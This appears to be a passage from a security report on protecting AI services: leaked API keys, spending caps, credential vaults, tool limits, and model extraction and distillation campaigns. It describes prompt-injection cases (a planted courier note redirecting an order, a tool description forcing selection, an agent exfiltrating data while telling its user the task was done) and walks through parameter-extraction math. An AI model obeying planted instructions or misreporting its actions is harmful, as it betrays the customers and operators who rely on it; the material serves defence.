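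The AI tool's part in the theft is less clear. The attackers may have tricked a model, or the tool may simply have worked for whoever controlled the engineer's computer. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element. He says the other steps, including the reuse of stolen credentials and "an over-broad deployment permission", were familiar and didn't require a model.

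The AI tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others that mattered more, and an internal assistant with wide access is well suited to that. But it would be wrong to call this a $6.3 billion prompt injection, or to assume that the theft would have failed without the tool. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blames North Korean hackers, and North Korea denies it.

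### How much unneeded access is there?

Measuring excess permission requires comparing what a program may do with what it actually does. Li and colleagues did part of this in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), using software to examine the code of 2,562 MCP applications. They found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions, such as those that run other programs. Less popular applications often contained a disproportionate share of the risky operations.

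Those totals show what the code uses, and much of that use is legitimate, as when a weather tool contacts a weather service. But an MCP server running on a developer's computer normally gets all the permissions of the person who started it, unless someone restricts it. If all 2,562 servers ran that way, about 44% would have network access that their code never used, and 52% would be able to run other programs without needing to. These percentages are rough, because many servers run elsewhere under tighter limits and a code scan can miss things.

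Cloud accounts provide a more direct comparison, although the data is older and isn't specific to AI. Microsoft, which sold a product for managing cloud permissions, reported in 2023 that people and programs with cloud accounts used just 1% of the permissions they had been given. Some unused permissions are still necessary. For example, an account that restores backups may go years without restoring one. But if only a tenth of the unused permissions were unnecessary, they would still outnumber the ones in use by about ten to one.

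Counting permissions also gives permission to read a public holiday calendar the same weight as permission to read every customer's address. Larkfield lost 2,000 addresses because of a single excessive permission on the order database.

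## What limits the damage from a leaked key or a deceived assistant?

Some keys will leak and some assistants will be fooled, so a company also needs defences that still work afterwards. These can limit how long and where a credential works, what it can be used for, how much can be spent with it, and how long misuse goes unnoticed.

### How long and where a credential works

The main alternative to storing an API key is for a program to prove its identity and receive a fresh access token each time. Suppose Larkfield's server runs on a cloud platform. The platform identifies the running program and gives it a signed statement of its identity. The server sends this statement to the model's provider, which verifies the signature, checks the details against Larkfield's rules, and returns an access token that soon expires. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* and OpenAI's *Workload identity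 federation* both describe this exchange. Larkfield then has no long-lived key that a developer could paste into a file.

Short-lived access tokens give less protection against a thief who acts quickly. The startup that lost $82,000 in 48 hours was losing about $1,700 an hour, so even a stolen token that lasted an hour could be expensive. But that token would be nearly useless to a relay that needs steady access, and an expired copy in an old log would be harmless. A thief who controls the server can keep requesting new tokens.

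The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists the drawbacks as extra engineering and more frequent logins. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends short-lived credentials for live services and build servers, but ordinary keys for local development, prototypes and scripts. That leaves a gap, because a programmer hurrying to get a prototype running is especially likely to type a key into the code.

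Larkfield can also restrict where a key works. If the provider accepts the key only from Larkfield's own network, a relay can't use it. Unit 42 recommends such restrictions where they are available. They don't stop a deceived assistant, because its requests come from the permitted network.

### What a credential can do

Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub credentials on web pages. Together, the credentials gave access to 9,720 projects, 4,270 of them private, with permission to change the code in every one. One credential gave access to 3,496 projects, while others gave access to none. If each credential had covered only the project its website needed, most of that access would not have existed.

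Giving each service its own key also makes a leaked key easier to cancel. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners left exposed keys active because each key was used for several jobs, and cancelling it would have interrupted them all. Anthropic now lets each program have its own service account, with separate roles and a separate record of use, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. If a stranger runs up charges, Larkfield can see which program's credential leaked.

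### Which spending caps stop a thief?

A hard cap makes the provider refuse requests once spending reaches a set limit, while a spending alert only sends a message and lets requests continue. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both, and customers have to turn on the hard cap themselves. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and Mistral's *Usage limits* also describe caps that stop requests.

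Customers who reach models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud have less protection. Microsoft acknowledges that its Azure OpenAI service has no hard spending limit. Budget alerts on Amazon's model service, Bedrock, don't stop spending, but AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* provides code that customers can use to build their own cut-off. AWS has begun to offer hard spending caps to a limited number of customers. The table is based on documentation from May to December 2026.

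| Provider | Can a customer set a cap that stops requests? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for the organisation or a project | Spending can slightly exceed the cap |
| Anthropic | Yes, for the organisation or a workspace (a division of the account) | A cap on the default workspace can miss some kinds of use |
| Google Cloud | Yes, for one service in one project at a time | Enforcement lags, and the customer pays the excess |
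| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | No, alerts only | The customer has to build a cut-off |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Only some customers | Reaching the cap stops everything in the project |

Anthropic also caps most customers' monthly spending by tier, at $500, $1,000 or $200,000. Larkfield spends about $2,200 a month, so it needs the highest of these tiers. At that tier's rate limits and the normal price of Claude Fable 5.2, a thief could spend $64 a minute on that model alone and would reach $200,000 in about 52 hours. Anthropic's limit on how suddenly use can grow would delay the thief only a little, because it rises every minute as use increases. The largest customers have no monthly cap unless they arrange one.

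Larkfield would do much better to set its own cap at, say, $3,000. In a normal month, that would leave a thief about $800 to spend. But the assistant would stop working when the money ran out, and at the rate the startup was losing money, $800 would last less than half an hour. For a bicycle shop, an outage is better than a larger bill, though that might not be true for a hospital. Larkfield also has to cancel the stolen key before it raises the cap, or the thief will spend the increase too.

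Monthly caps reset, so a thief who still has the key on the first of the month gets a new allowance and can use all of it before Larkfield's customers do. Daily caps would help, and Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that can apply them to each developer. But someone who stole the provider's key from behind the gateway could bypass them.

Customers should also check what a cap does before relying on it, because the rules change. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project limit that rejected requests once it was reached. A post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, complains that the monthly budget had become a soft threshold that didn't block requests. OpenAI has since restored hard limits as an option.

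### How soon someone notices

Spending alerts can't arrive before the cost data they rely on. Google Cloud usually reports actual costs within a day but can take longer, so its spending caps use faster estimates for some services.

Alerts for unusual spending don't require the customer to guess the right threshold. In August 2026, AWS extended its automatic alerts to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude (AWS, 2026). These alerts should catch a relay, but probably not a thief who adds $7 a day to Larkfield's bill.

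Decoy credentials can reveal a theft before any charges appear. Larkfield could leave a fake key, which no real program uses, in the assistant's settings. Any attempt to use it would show that someone had read the settings. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) studies decoys for AI agents, partly because output filters can miss a key that the model has encoded or leaked over several replies. A decoy gives no warning if the thief never tries it.

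### Keeping credentials away from the model

A model can't reveal a key it has never received. In a safer design, the model requests an action, and a separate component decides whether to allow it and, if so, adds the key.

Suppose a customer asks Larkfield for her delivery charge back. The model writes a request to refund $4 on her order. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that $4 is no more than she paid for delivery, and that nobody has refunded it already. The code then attaches the credential, sends the request only to the refund system, and returns only the result to the model.

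Models are unreliable at judging where a credential should go. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested seven models and found that they consistently gave credentials to illegitimate destinations. Some did so while monitoring an inbox, even though the user had never asked them to log in to anything. Explicitly checking the destination reduced leaks and helped the models finish legitimate tasks. Stricter policies reduced leaks partly by making the models less willing to act at all.

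*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which a separate component holds all the credentials and restricts the destination, size and frequency of requests. An attacker who took over the agent could still send requests through that component, but would have no key to steal and resell.

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their company's version, the vault that passed all 16 checks. In one experiment, code with no credential of its own used the vault to contact GitHub, and GitHub accepted the request as authenticated. The code then contacted websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of them had received the credential. A system with no internet connection would also leak nothing, but the successful GitHub request rules out that explanation.

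In the other experiment, nothing leaked, but the vault put a key for an economic-data service in the wrong part of the request, and the service rejected it.

The evaluation doesn't show how much the vault reduces successful attacks. Kenney and colleagues didn't try to deceive a model, and they didn't repeat the checks on a system without the vault, so they have no attack success rate for either setup. They scored the risk from planted instructions themselves, at 25 without the vault and 12 with it. They also didn't test what happens if a website redirects a request elsewhere or if an attacker controls the approved destination. There is even less evidence for a similar design in *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), which describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

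Defenses need to be compared carefully because faults in a test can distort the results. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a test in which planted instructions had apparently succeeded against a small open-weight model 62.8% of the time. Much of that figure came from faults in the test, including attacks that never reached the model. In the corrected version, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. Adding a component that checked tool requests therefore couldn't reduce the number of successful attacks, and it raised the number of harmless tasks refused from one to two out of 12.

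Even a perfect vault would not stop harmful actions that the assistant is permitted to take. Suppose Larkfield's assistant may change the delivery address on the current customer's order. A thief plants a line in a courier's note saying the parcel must go to a new collection point, which misleads the model into requesting the change. The request concerns the right customer and uses a permitted tool, so the vault attaches the credential, and the thief collects the customer's set of wheels.

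### Limits on tools

The attack on Larkfield in the previous section failed when the assistant's access token covered only the logged-in customer. Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate credentials for reading and writing. If the order lookup uses a read-only credential, no message can make it change an order. Larkfield can then give write access to the few tools that need it, such as the refund tool.

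Offering the model fewer tools also helps. In a pilot for *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), planted instructions succeeded in about 15% of 108 runs when an agent had the usual set of tools, and in none of another 108 runs when it saw only two or three tools at a time. The pilot used one agent and six tasks. The zero was nearly guaranteed because the tools the attacker needed were usually unavailable, which is also how least privilege is supposed to work.

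But how the tools are chosen matters. *Beyond Plain MCP* also tested a model that chose tools by reading their descriptions. When a malicious tool's description contained an instruction to always select it, the model selected it in all 39 tasks. Larkfield should therefore set the list of tools in its own code.

A company can require a person's approval for some actions. The usual objection is that people who see too many requests stop reading them. Larkfield's assistant handles a thousand conversations a day. If each conversation needed two approvals and a careful employee spent ten seconds on each approval, the job would take more than five and a half hours a day, and I doubt anyone would still be careful by the second hour. Invariant Labs' remark that many users choose "Always Allow" also supports the objection, though it is an observation rather than a measurement.

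The standard response is to require approval only for consequential actions. Kenney and colleagues would require it for money transfers, deletions, publishing outside the company, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive requests. At Larkfield, that might mean a handful of large refunds and address changes a day. This is sensible, but they didn't test whether people read a short list more carefully than a long one. It also doesn't protect the many small actions that go through without approval.

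The person approving a request also has to see what it will do. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* reports one successful attack on a leading model, in which the agent sent out the data and told its user only that the ordinary task was done. If Larkfield's approval screen showed the model's summary, a deceived model could describe the theft of the wheels as a routine update. The screen should show the old address, the new address and the value of the order, all taken directly from the request and the database.

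### How slowly people repair leaks

These limits matter more because owners are slow to cancel leaked keys. Of the credentials that worked in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026, according to GitGuardian. Fewer than one in ten of the remaining credentials stopped working in that year. At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the rest to stop working.

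Leaked keys are removed faster when their owners are warned. Without a warning, about 10% of the keys that Demir and colleagues studied disappeared from web pages in the first month. After the researchers emailed the owners, about half disappeared within two weeks, including 71% of the OpenAI keys.

Many owners removed a key without revoking it, so any copies in caches and archives remained usable. Of the 1,175 keys that worked at the start, 865 still worked after two weeks and 660 after almost six months. Owners may have thought that removal was enough or that the key was harmless. Some told the researchers that their keys were safe to publish, then learned that the keys allowed more than they had realised.

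Demir and colleagues note that when credentials are publicly exposed, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable them, notify the owner, or do both. Automatic disabling can break a working service without notice, but this is usually less harmful than leaving a key active when anyone can copy it.

### What to do after a leak

Larkfield should revoke the key first, even if that stops the assistant for a while. At the startup's rate of loss, each ten minutes of discussion would cost about $285. If the thief is using the assistant's tools instead of a key, Larkfield should disconnect the tools.

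Next, Larkfield replaces the key and restarts the assistant. The new key should go only on a machine that Larkfield trusts. If malware on a developer's laptop stole the old key, it would steal a replacement saved there just as quickly. Companies that have practised the switch can do it in minutes, which makes it easier to revoke a leaked key without hesitating.

Larkfield then looks for other ways in that the thief may have created. Unit 42 warns that someone with a developer's stolen account can make new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts and logs. Larkfield should delete any key or app permission that nobody can explain, and restore the limits and logs. If the thief had a staff member's login, Larkfield has to change that login and end any open sessions before creating the replacement key, or the thief could copy the new key too.

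Larkfield should then review what the thief did. The provider's records may show which models the thief used, from where, and whether the thief opened any stored files. Larkfield needs this information to dispute the bill and work out whether it has to warn customers. It should also replace any other credentials the thief could have read.

Larkfield can look for the source of the leak last, because the old key no longer works, but it shouldn't skip this step. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues sent their warnings, they counted 706 exposures on the affected websites. Almost six months later they counted 1,019, probably because developers had accidentally published keys again.

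## How much of a model can be copied through its API?

An outsider can sometimes calculate a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have done this completely for very small models, but for large language models they have recovered only the final layer. Imitating a model's behaviour is much easier, and takes a large number of its answers and another model to train on them. OWASP now lists both attacks under Unbounded Consumption, although a defence that stops outsiders from calculating the weights may do nothing to stop them from imitating the model.

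### Solving for the weights of a small model

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how little it can take to copy a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability.

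A logistic regression model adds a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs, then converts the total into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can recover the total as ln(p / (1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with n weights and a bias has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided no query's equation follows from the others.

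Suppose Larkfield uses such a model to spot fraudulent orders, and its website returns the score. The input x₁ is 1 if the delivery and billing addresses differ, and x₂ is 1 if the customer has ordered before. Each is otherwise 0. A thief who wants the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b sends three queries.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0180 | −4 | b = −4 |
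| 1 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | w₁ + b = −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0067 | −5 | w₂ + b = −5 |

So b is −4, w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −1. The thief can work out the fourth case, a returning customer with a different delivery address, without querying the model. The total is 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, which gives a probability of about 12%. The thief also knows that an earlier order lowers the score, so buying a cheap bell first would lower the score for a bicycle order placed with a stolen card. Tramèr and colleagues list evading fraud and spam filters among the motives for extraction, along with avoiding per-query charges.

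In tests on models they had trained themselves on public data sets, the researchers copied logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not on the amount of training data. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, they used 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, to build a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of test inputs.

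These methods don't work on large language models, which have far more parameters. Some of the later methods for small networks also require an attacker to change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, which isn't possible with a language model because its input is text tokens.

### One layer of a large model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of a commercial model, starting at the output end. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists. The final layer takes a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called the hidden vector, and multiplies it by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

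The scores can't vary freely, because a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector, determines them. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four text tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b. Its final layer gives the four tokens the scores a, b, a + b and 2a + b. A prompt that produces a = 1 and b = 2 gives the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, and one that produces a = 3 and b = 1 gives 3, 1, 4, 7. If a third prompt produces a = 4 and b = 3, the scores are 4, 3, 7, 11, which is the sum of the first two lists.

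Every later list of scores from this model will be a mixture of the first two. An attacker who sees only the scores can therefore collect many lists, count how many are independent (the rank of the collected matrix), and conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

The same lists reveal the final layer up to a linear change of coordinates. For example, doubling every number in the hidden vector and halving all the layer's weights gives the same scores, so the attacker can't tell the two cases apart. More generally, if W is the final layer's matrix and h the hidden vector, then Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h) for any invertible matrix G. The attacker therefore recovers WG for some unknown G.

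Because of rounding errors, real score lists are never exactly dependent on one another. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop in those values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, the method estimated 2,047.

Commercial APIs didn't return every score. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias feature let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by pushing a few tokens at a time into the top five. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the sizes the researchers found.

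| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) | Withheld | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers didn't extract the final layer of either GPT-3.5 model, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these prices no longer apply.

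The final layer is a small part of a model. Meta's LLaMA 65B has a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its final layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. This layer only turns a finished hidden vector into scores. The earlier layers compute that vector from the customer's question. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, although the hidden size is a clue to the model's total size, which developers often keep secret. They also saw no obvious way to recover the next layer down, because the earlier layers aren't linear.

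There seems to have been little progress on this since. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers a reason why the attack has stopped at one layer. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the final layer could change without altering any output, because the inputs never exercised them. No number of queries can reveal a weight that has no effect on the outputs. Khilar, an independent researcher, says the note explains this limit but contains no new attack, and leaves open whether the same holds for realistic models.

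But most people who want to copy a commercial model want its behaviour, so they wouldn't need those 1,792 weights. Any values that give the same answers would work just as well. Khilar's result is therefore much less of an obstacle to building a model that behaves the same than to recovering the exact weights.

### Training an imitation

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without solving equations for its weights. Suppose a company wants its own small model to be as good as Claude at diagnosing bicycle faults. It writes 50,000 questions about squeaks and slipping chains, sends them to Claude, and discards the poor answers. It sets aside some of the remaining questions for a test, then trains its model to predict Claude's answers to the rest, one token at a time.

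The test has to compare the company's model before training, the same model after training, and Claude. If the company's model scored 60% before and 75% after, and Claude scores 80%, then distillation closed three-quarters of the gap on questions of this kind. The model may be no better at other subjects, such as tax law, because a student model learns mainly what the questions covered. A small student may also be unable to match its teacher, however many answers it is trained on.

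Developers can collect reasoning and grades from a model as well as finished answers. Anthropic says that some of the prompts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. This reasoning is useful training text, even if it doesn't accurately record how Claude reached its answer, because a model trained on it can learn a method as well as a result. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade work against a set of criteria. Developers can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training favours the attempts that score well.

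The answers are cheap compared with the cost of developing a leading model. At the normal price of Claude Fable 5.2, 16 million exchanges would cost about $700,000 if each used 500 text tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Coding sessions can be far longer, so the answers for a large campaign could cost several times more, and training the student would add to that. But the answers would still cost much less than the reported $78 million for training GPT-4.

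### The campaigns that developers describe

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributed only about 150,000, or under 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in these attributions, citing several kinds of evidence. The accounts it links to DeepSeek shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Request metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and could compare it with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

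This evidence is fairly specific, and the accused companies could presumably identify any errors. But Anthropic's post doesn't include the logs behind its conclusions, so outsiders have to take the attributions on trust.

A larger accusation followed in a letter from Anthropic dated June 10 and seen by Reuters. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

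OpenAI has made similar complaints. In February 2026 it sent a House committee a memo, which Mahmood cited when discussing distillation in written testimony to the committee that April. OpenAI later described the summer campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also raised the issue in an April 23 memo, accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information.

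### The advisory of September 8, 2026

In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the extraction.

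The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. MiniMax allegedly took reasoning and coding skills from Claude and Gemini models for its M2, and used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Z.AI had allegedly distilled billions of text tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. When a provider blocked one route, the requests switched automatically to another.

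Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It says DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list of models DeepSeek supposedly copied includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025. DeepSeek may have used newer Claude models for later versions of V3, in which case only the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself released as an open-weight model. Neither problem disproves the main accusation, but both suggest that somebody assembled the lists in a hurry.

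The advisory is also not fully independent of the developers' accounts. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence, though they presumably have their own intelligence too.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported, but the Chinese government rejected the US claims. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses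 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

These replies defend distillation as a practice and reject the accusations as a whole, but they don't address the specific evidence, such as the fraudulent accounts or the requests that Anthropic traced to named staff.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition?

The American and Chinese governments agree that distillation is a normal technique. The American advisory calls it "legitimate and useful", and the Chinese commerce ministry calls it neutral and says developers everywhere use it, including American ones. They disagree about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor has forbidden it.

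The argument for calling this copying theft is that a rival gets much of the benefit of an ability the developer spent heavily to build, for only the price of the answers. The argument against is that the developer still has its model and sold the answers willingly, at least to the customer it thought it was dealing with. Companies have also long bought their competitors' products to learn from them.

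Breach of contract is a more modest claim and easier to support. Anthropic alleged this in February, although Fortune (2026) described the alleged violation as one of "corporate law". The advisory also says that the companies' methods of access violated terms of use. But a contract binds only whoever agreed to it, which may be a relay operator using a false name, and a court in California may have little power over a company in Shanghai or Hangzhou.

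In mid-2026, export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune after the Alibaba letter. Those controls restrict what companies may ship, such as advanced chips, but a distiller receives only text.

China's charge of a double standard has some merit. In July 2026 its commerce ministry said it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). If so, distillation can't be an attack only when Chinese companies do it. But many Chinese developers publish their weights. Training on the answers of a published model is different from opening 25,000 accounts under false pretences to reach a model whose owner has denied you access.

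The false accounts are still the strongest part of the American case, because that part doesn't depend on how the courts treat training on a model's answers.

### How much of a rival's progress does it explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that these laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. If the Chinese government is right about self-reliance, distillation explains little of that progress.

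All of them have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and fast progress by Chinese companies might suggest that the controls don't work. Anthropic replies that distillation explains much of this progress, and that distillation also requires advanced chips. This could be true, but it is also the explanation that best suits Anthropic's policy.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much of a model has been copied. Refining a trained model takes far fewer examples than training one from nothing, so a few hundred thousand good ones could matter a great deal. A company could also collect millions of answers and find most of them useless. The $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek quoted is a poor guide too. The advisory calls it misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, though adding even a few million dollars for those answers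 would leave the total low for a leading model.

How companies respond to losing access is a better guide. In November 2026 The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the US government and American developers were clamping down on tactics that Chinese companies had "long relied on". Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, describes a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, and adds that Z.ai's next flagship model was running late. If Moonshot did look for other models to distill, it presumably thinks distillation is worth the trouble.

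That still isn't a measurement, because the US tightened access to chips in the same month and a slowdown now could come from either cause. AI models are also delayed for many ordinary reasons. The proper test, as in the bicycle example, would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on the American answers and one trained without them. Only the accused companies could run it, and they have no reason to publish the result.

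Distillation probably saved these companies much time and money on particular skills, especially coding and tool use, which accounted for most of the alleged traffic. It is less likely to explain most of their progress, because a company still has to build a strong model of its own before another model's answers can improve it much, and that takes engineers, data and computing power.

### Withholding probabilities

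The simplest defence against parameter extraction is to return less information. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues found that they could still copy models that returned only a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", but this took up to 100 times as many queries. Carlini and colleagues could also extract parameters without seeing log probabilities, as long as they could use logit bias. Their most accurate way of doing this took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when they could see the probabilities.

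Removing logit bias as well would stop the attack, but some customers use it to keep a model's answers within a fixed format, and researchers use it to adjust a model's behaviour without retraining. Letting customers list forbidden tokens instead would preserve some of those uses. Log probabilities are also useful to honest customers. Larkfield, for example, might want to know whether its assistant gives a 99% or a 55% probability that a message is a complaint before sending the message to a manager.

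Adding random noise to the scores gives limited protection. In Khilar's toy model, an attacker could still find the hidden size when the noise was about as large as the scores. The recovered layer became less accurate in proportion to the noise, but the noise would also make the scores less accurate for every other user.

These defenses do little against distillation, which needs only ordinary text. Providers can make a model's answers less useful for training by hiding its reasoning. But honest customers then pay for reasoning they can't check, and the people running the campaign that OpenAI described still obtained some of the hidden reasoning.

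### Rate limits and account checks

A rate limit works well against an attack that needs a huge number of queries from one account. Finding the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo took up to 40 million queries, which would take about four weeks at 1,000 a minute.

Distillers can spread their requests out. The figures in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba come to an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. Larkfield's assistant makes about 2,000 calls a day, so a limit low enough to slow the average distilling account would shut Larkfield down almost at once. (Some of the accounts were probably much busier than others, and a limit might catch those.)

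That makes it important to know who is behind each account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it says distillers exploited most often. These accounts are meant for people with little money or no established company, who may find it hardest to produce the right documents. Identity checks also make the provider hold more personal data, which someone could steal. They do little to stop requests made through a real customer's stolen account.

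### Detection and altered answers

A single request used for distillation can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful, well-reasoned data analysis. It says the sign of distillation is tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and it has built classifiers to look for such patterns. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests.

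Honest customers do some of these things too. A startup that has just launched a popular app will have a new account and very heavy use. Larkfield sends messages all day on the narrow subject of bicycle parts, each with the same standing instructions.

Even a fairly accurate detector could flag mostly innocent people, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and nearly 100,000 others, so more than four out of five flagged accounts would belong to innocent customers. Looking at groups of accounts together should work better, since honest strangers rarely share a payment card. But it requires analysing customers' prompts in bulk, which some customers will dislike.

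If a provider mistakes a customer for a distiller and suspends the account, the customer at least knows and can appeal. The agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. The Next Web objects that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. If Larkfield's assistant began giving slightly wrong advice about which brake pads fit which wheel, Larkfield would probably blame the model or itself. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that won't degrade the service for legitimate customers, but gives no test results.

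### Watermarking

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's choice of words. For example, the provider could secretly divide the vocabulary in half and have the model slightly favour one half. Ordinary text would use the favoured half about 50% of the time. If 550 of 1,000 tokens came from the favoured half, that would be more than three standard deviations above chance and strong evidence of the watermark.

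A student model trained on watermarked answers may pick up a faint version of the watermark's bias. If it chose words from the favoured half of the vocabulary only 51% of the time, the provider would need about 25,000 text tokens of its output for equally strong evidence. The provider could collect those from a public model in an afternoon.

A watermark can only help prove copying after it has happened. A distiller who suspects one can try to remove it by having another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. Watermarking does little harm to honest users in ordinary prose, where many words would do. In code or arithmetic, only one next token may be correct, so the provider has to choose between a weaker watermark and more mistakes.

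### When one provider blocks a distiller

Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta suggests that blocking a distiller at one provider partly shifts the problem to others, which is why both Anthropic and the agencies want providers to share what they know about suspicious accounts. Sharing should make it harder for a distiller to start again elsewhere, but it would also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flagged Larkfield and the others trusted the warning, Larkfield could lose its assistant and every replacement in the same week.

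## How could someone take the weights themselves?

A thief who wants the exact weights of a large model has to copy the files that hold them, since nobody has worked out more than the final layer from a model's answers. The developer usually keeps those files in many places, and some of its business partners may have copies too.

### Where developers keep weights

A model's weights first exist in a training cluster, where thousands of chips train one model for weeks or months. With that many chips, something often breaks, so the training software regularly saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, from which engineers can restart. A long run can leave many checkpoints in storage. The late ones may be almost as useful as the finished model to a thief who can do the last stages of training.

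Developers also keep the finished weights in storage, with backups. Researchers make further copies for experiments, including versions the developer wouldn't release, such as models without safety training.

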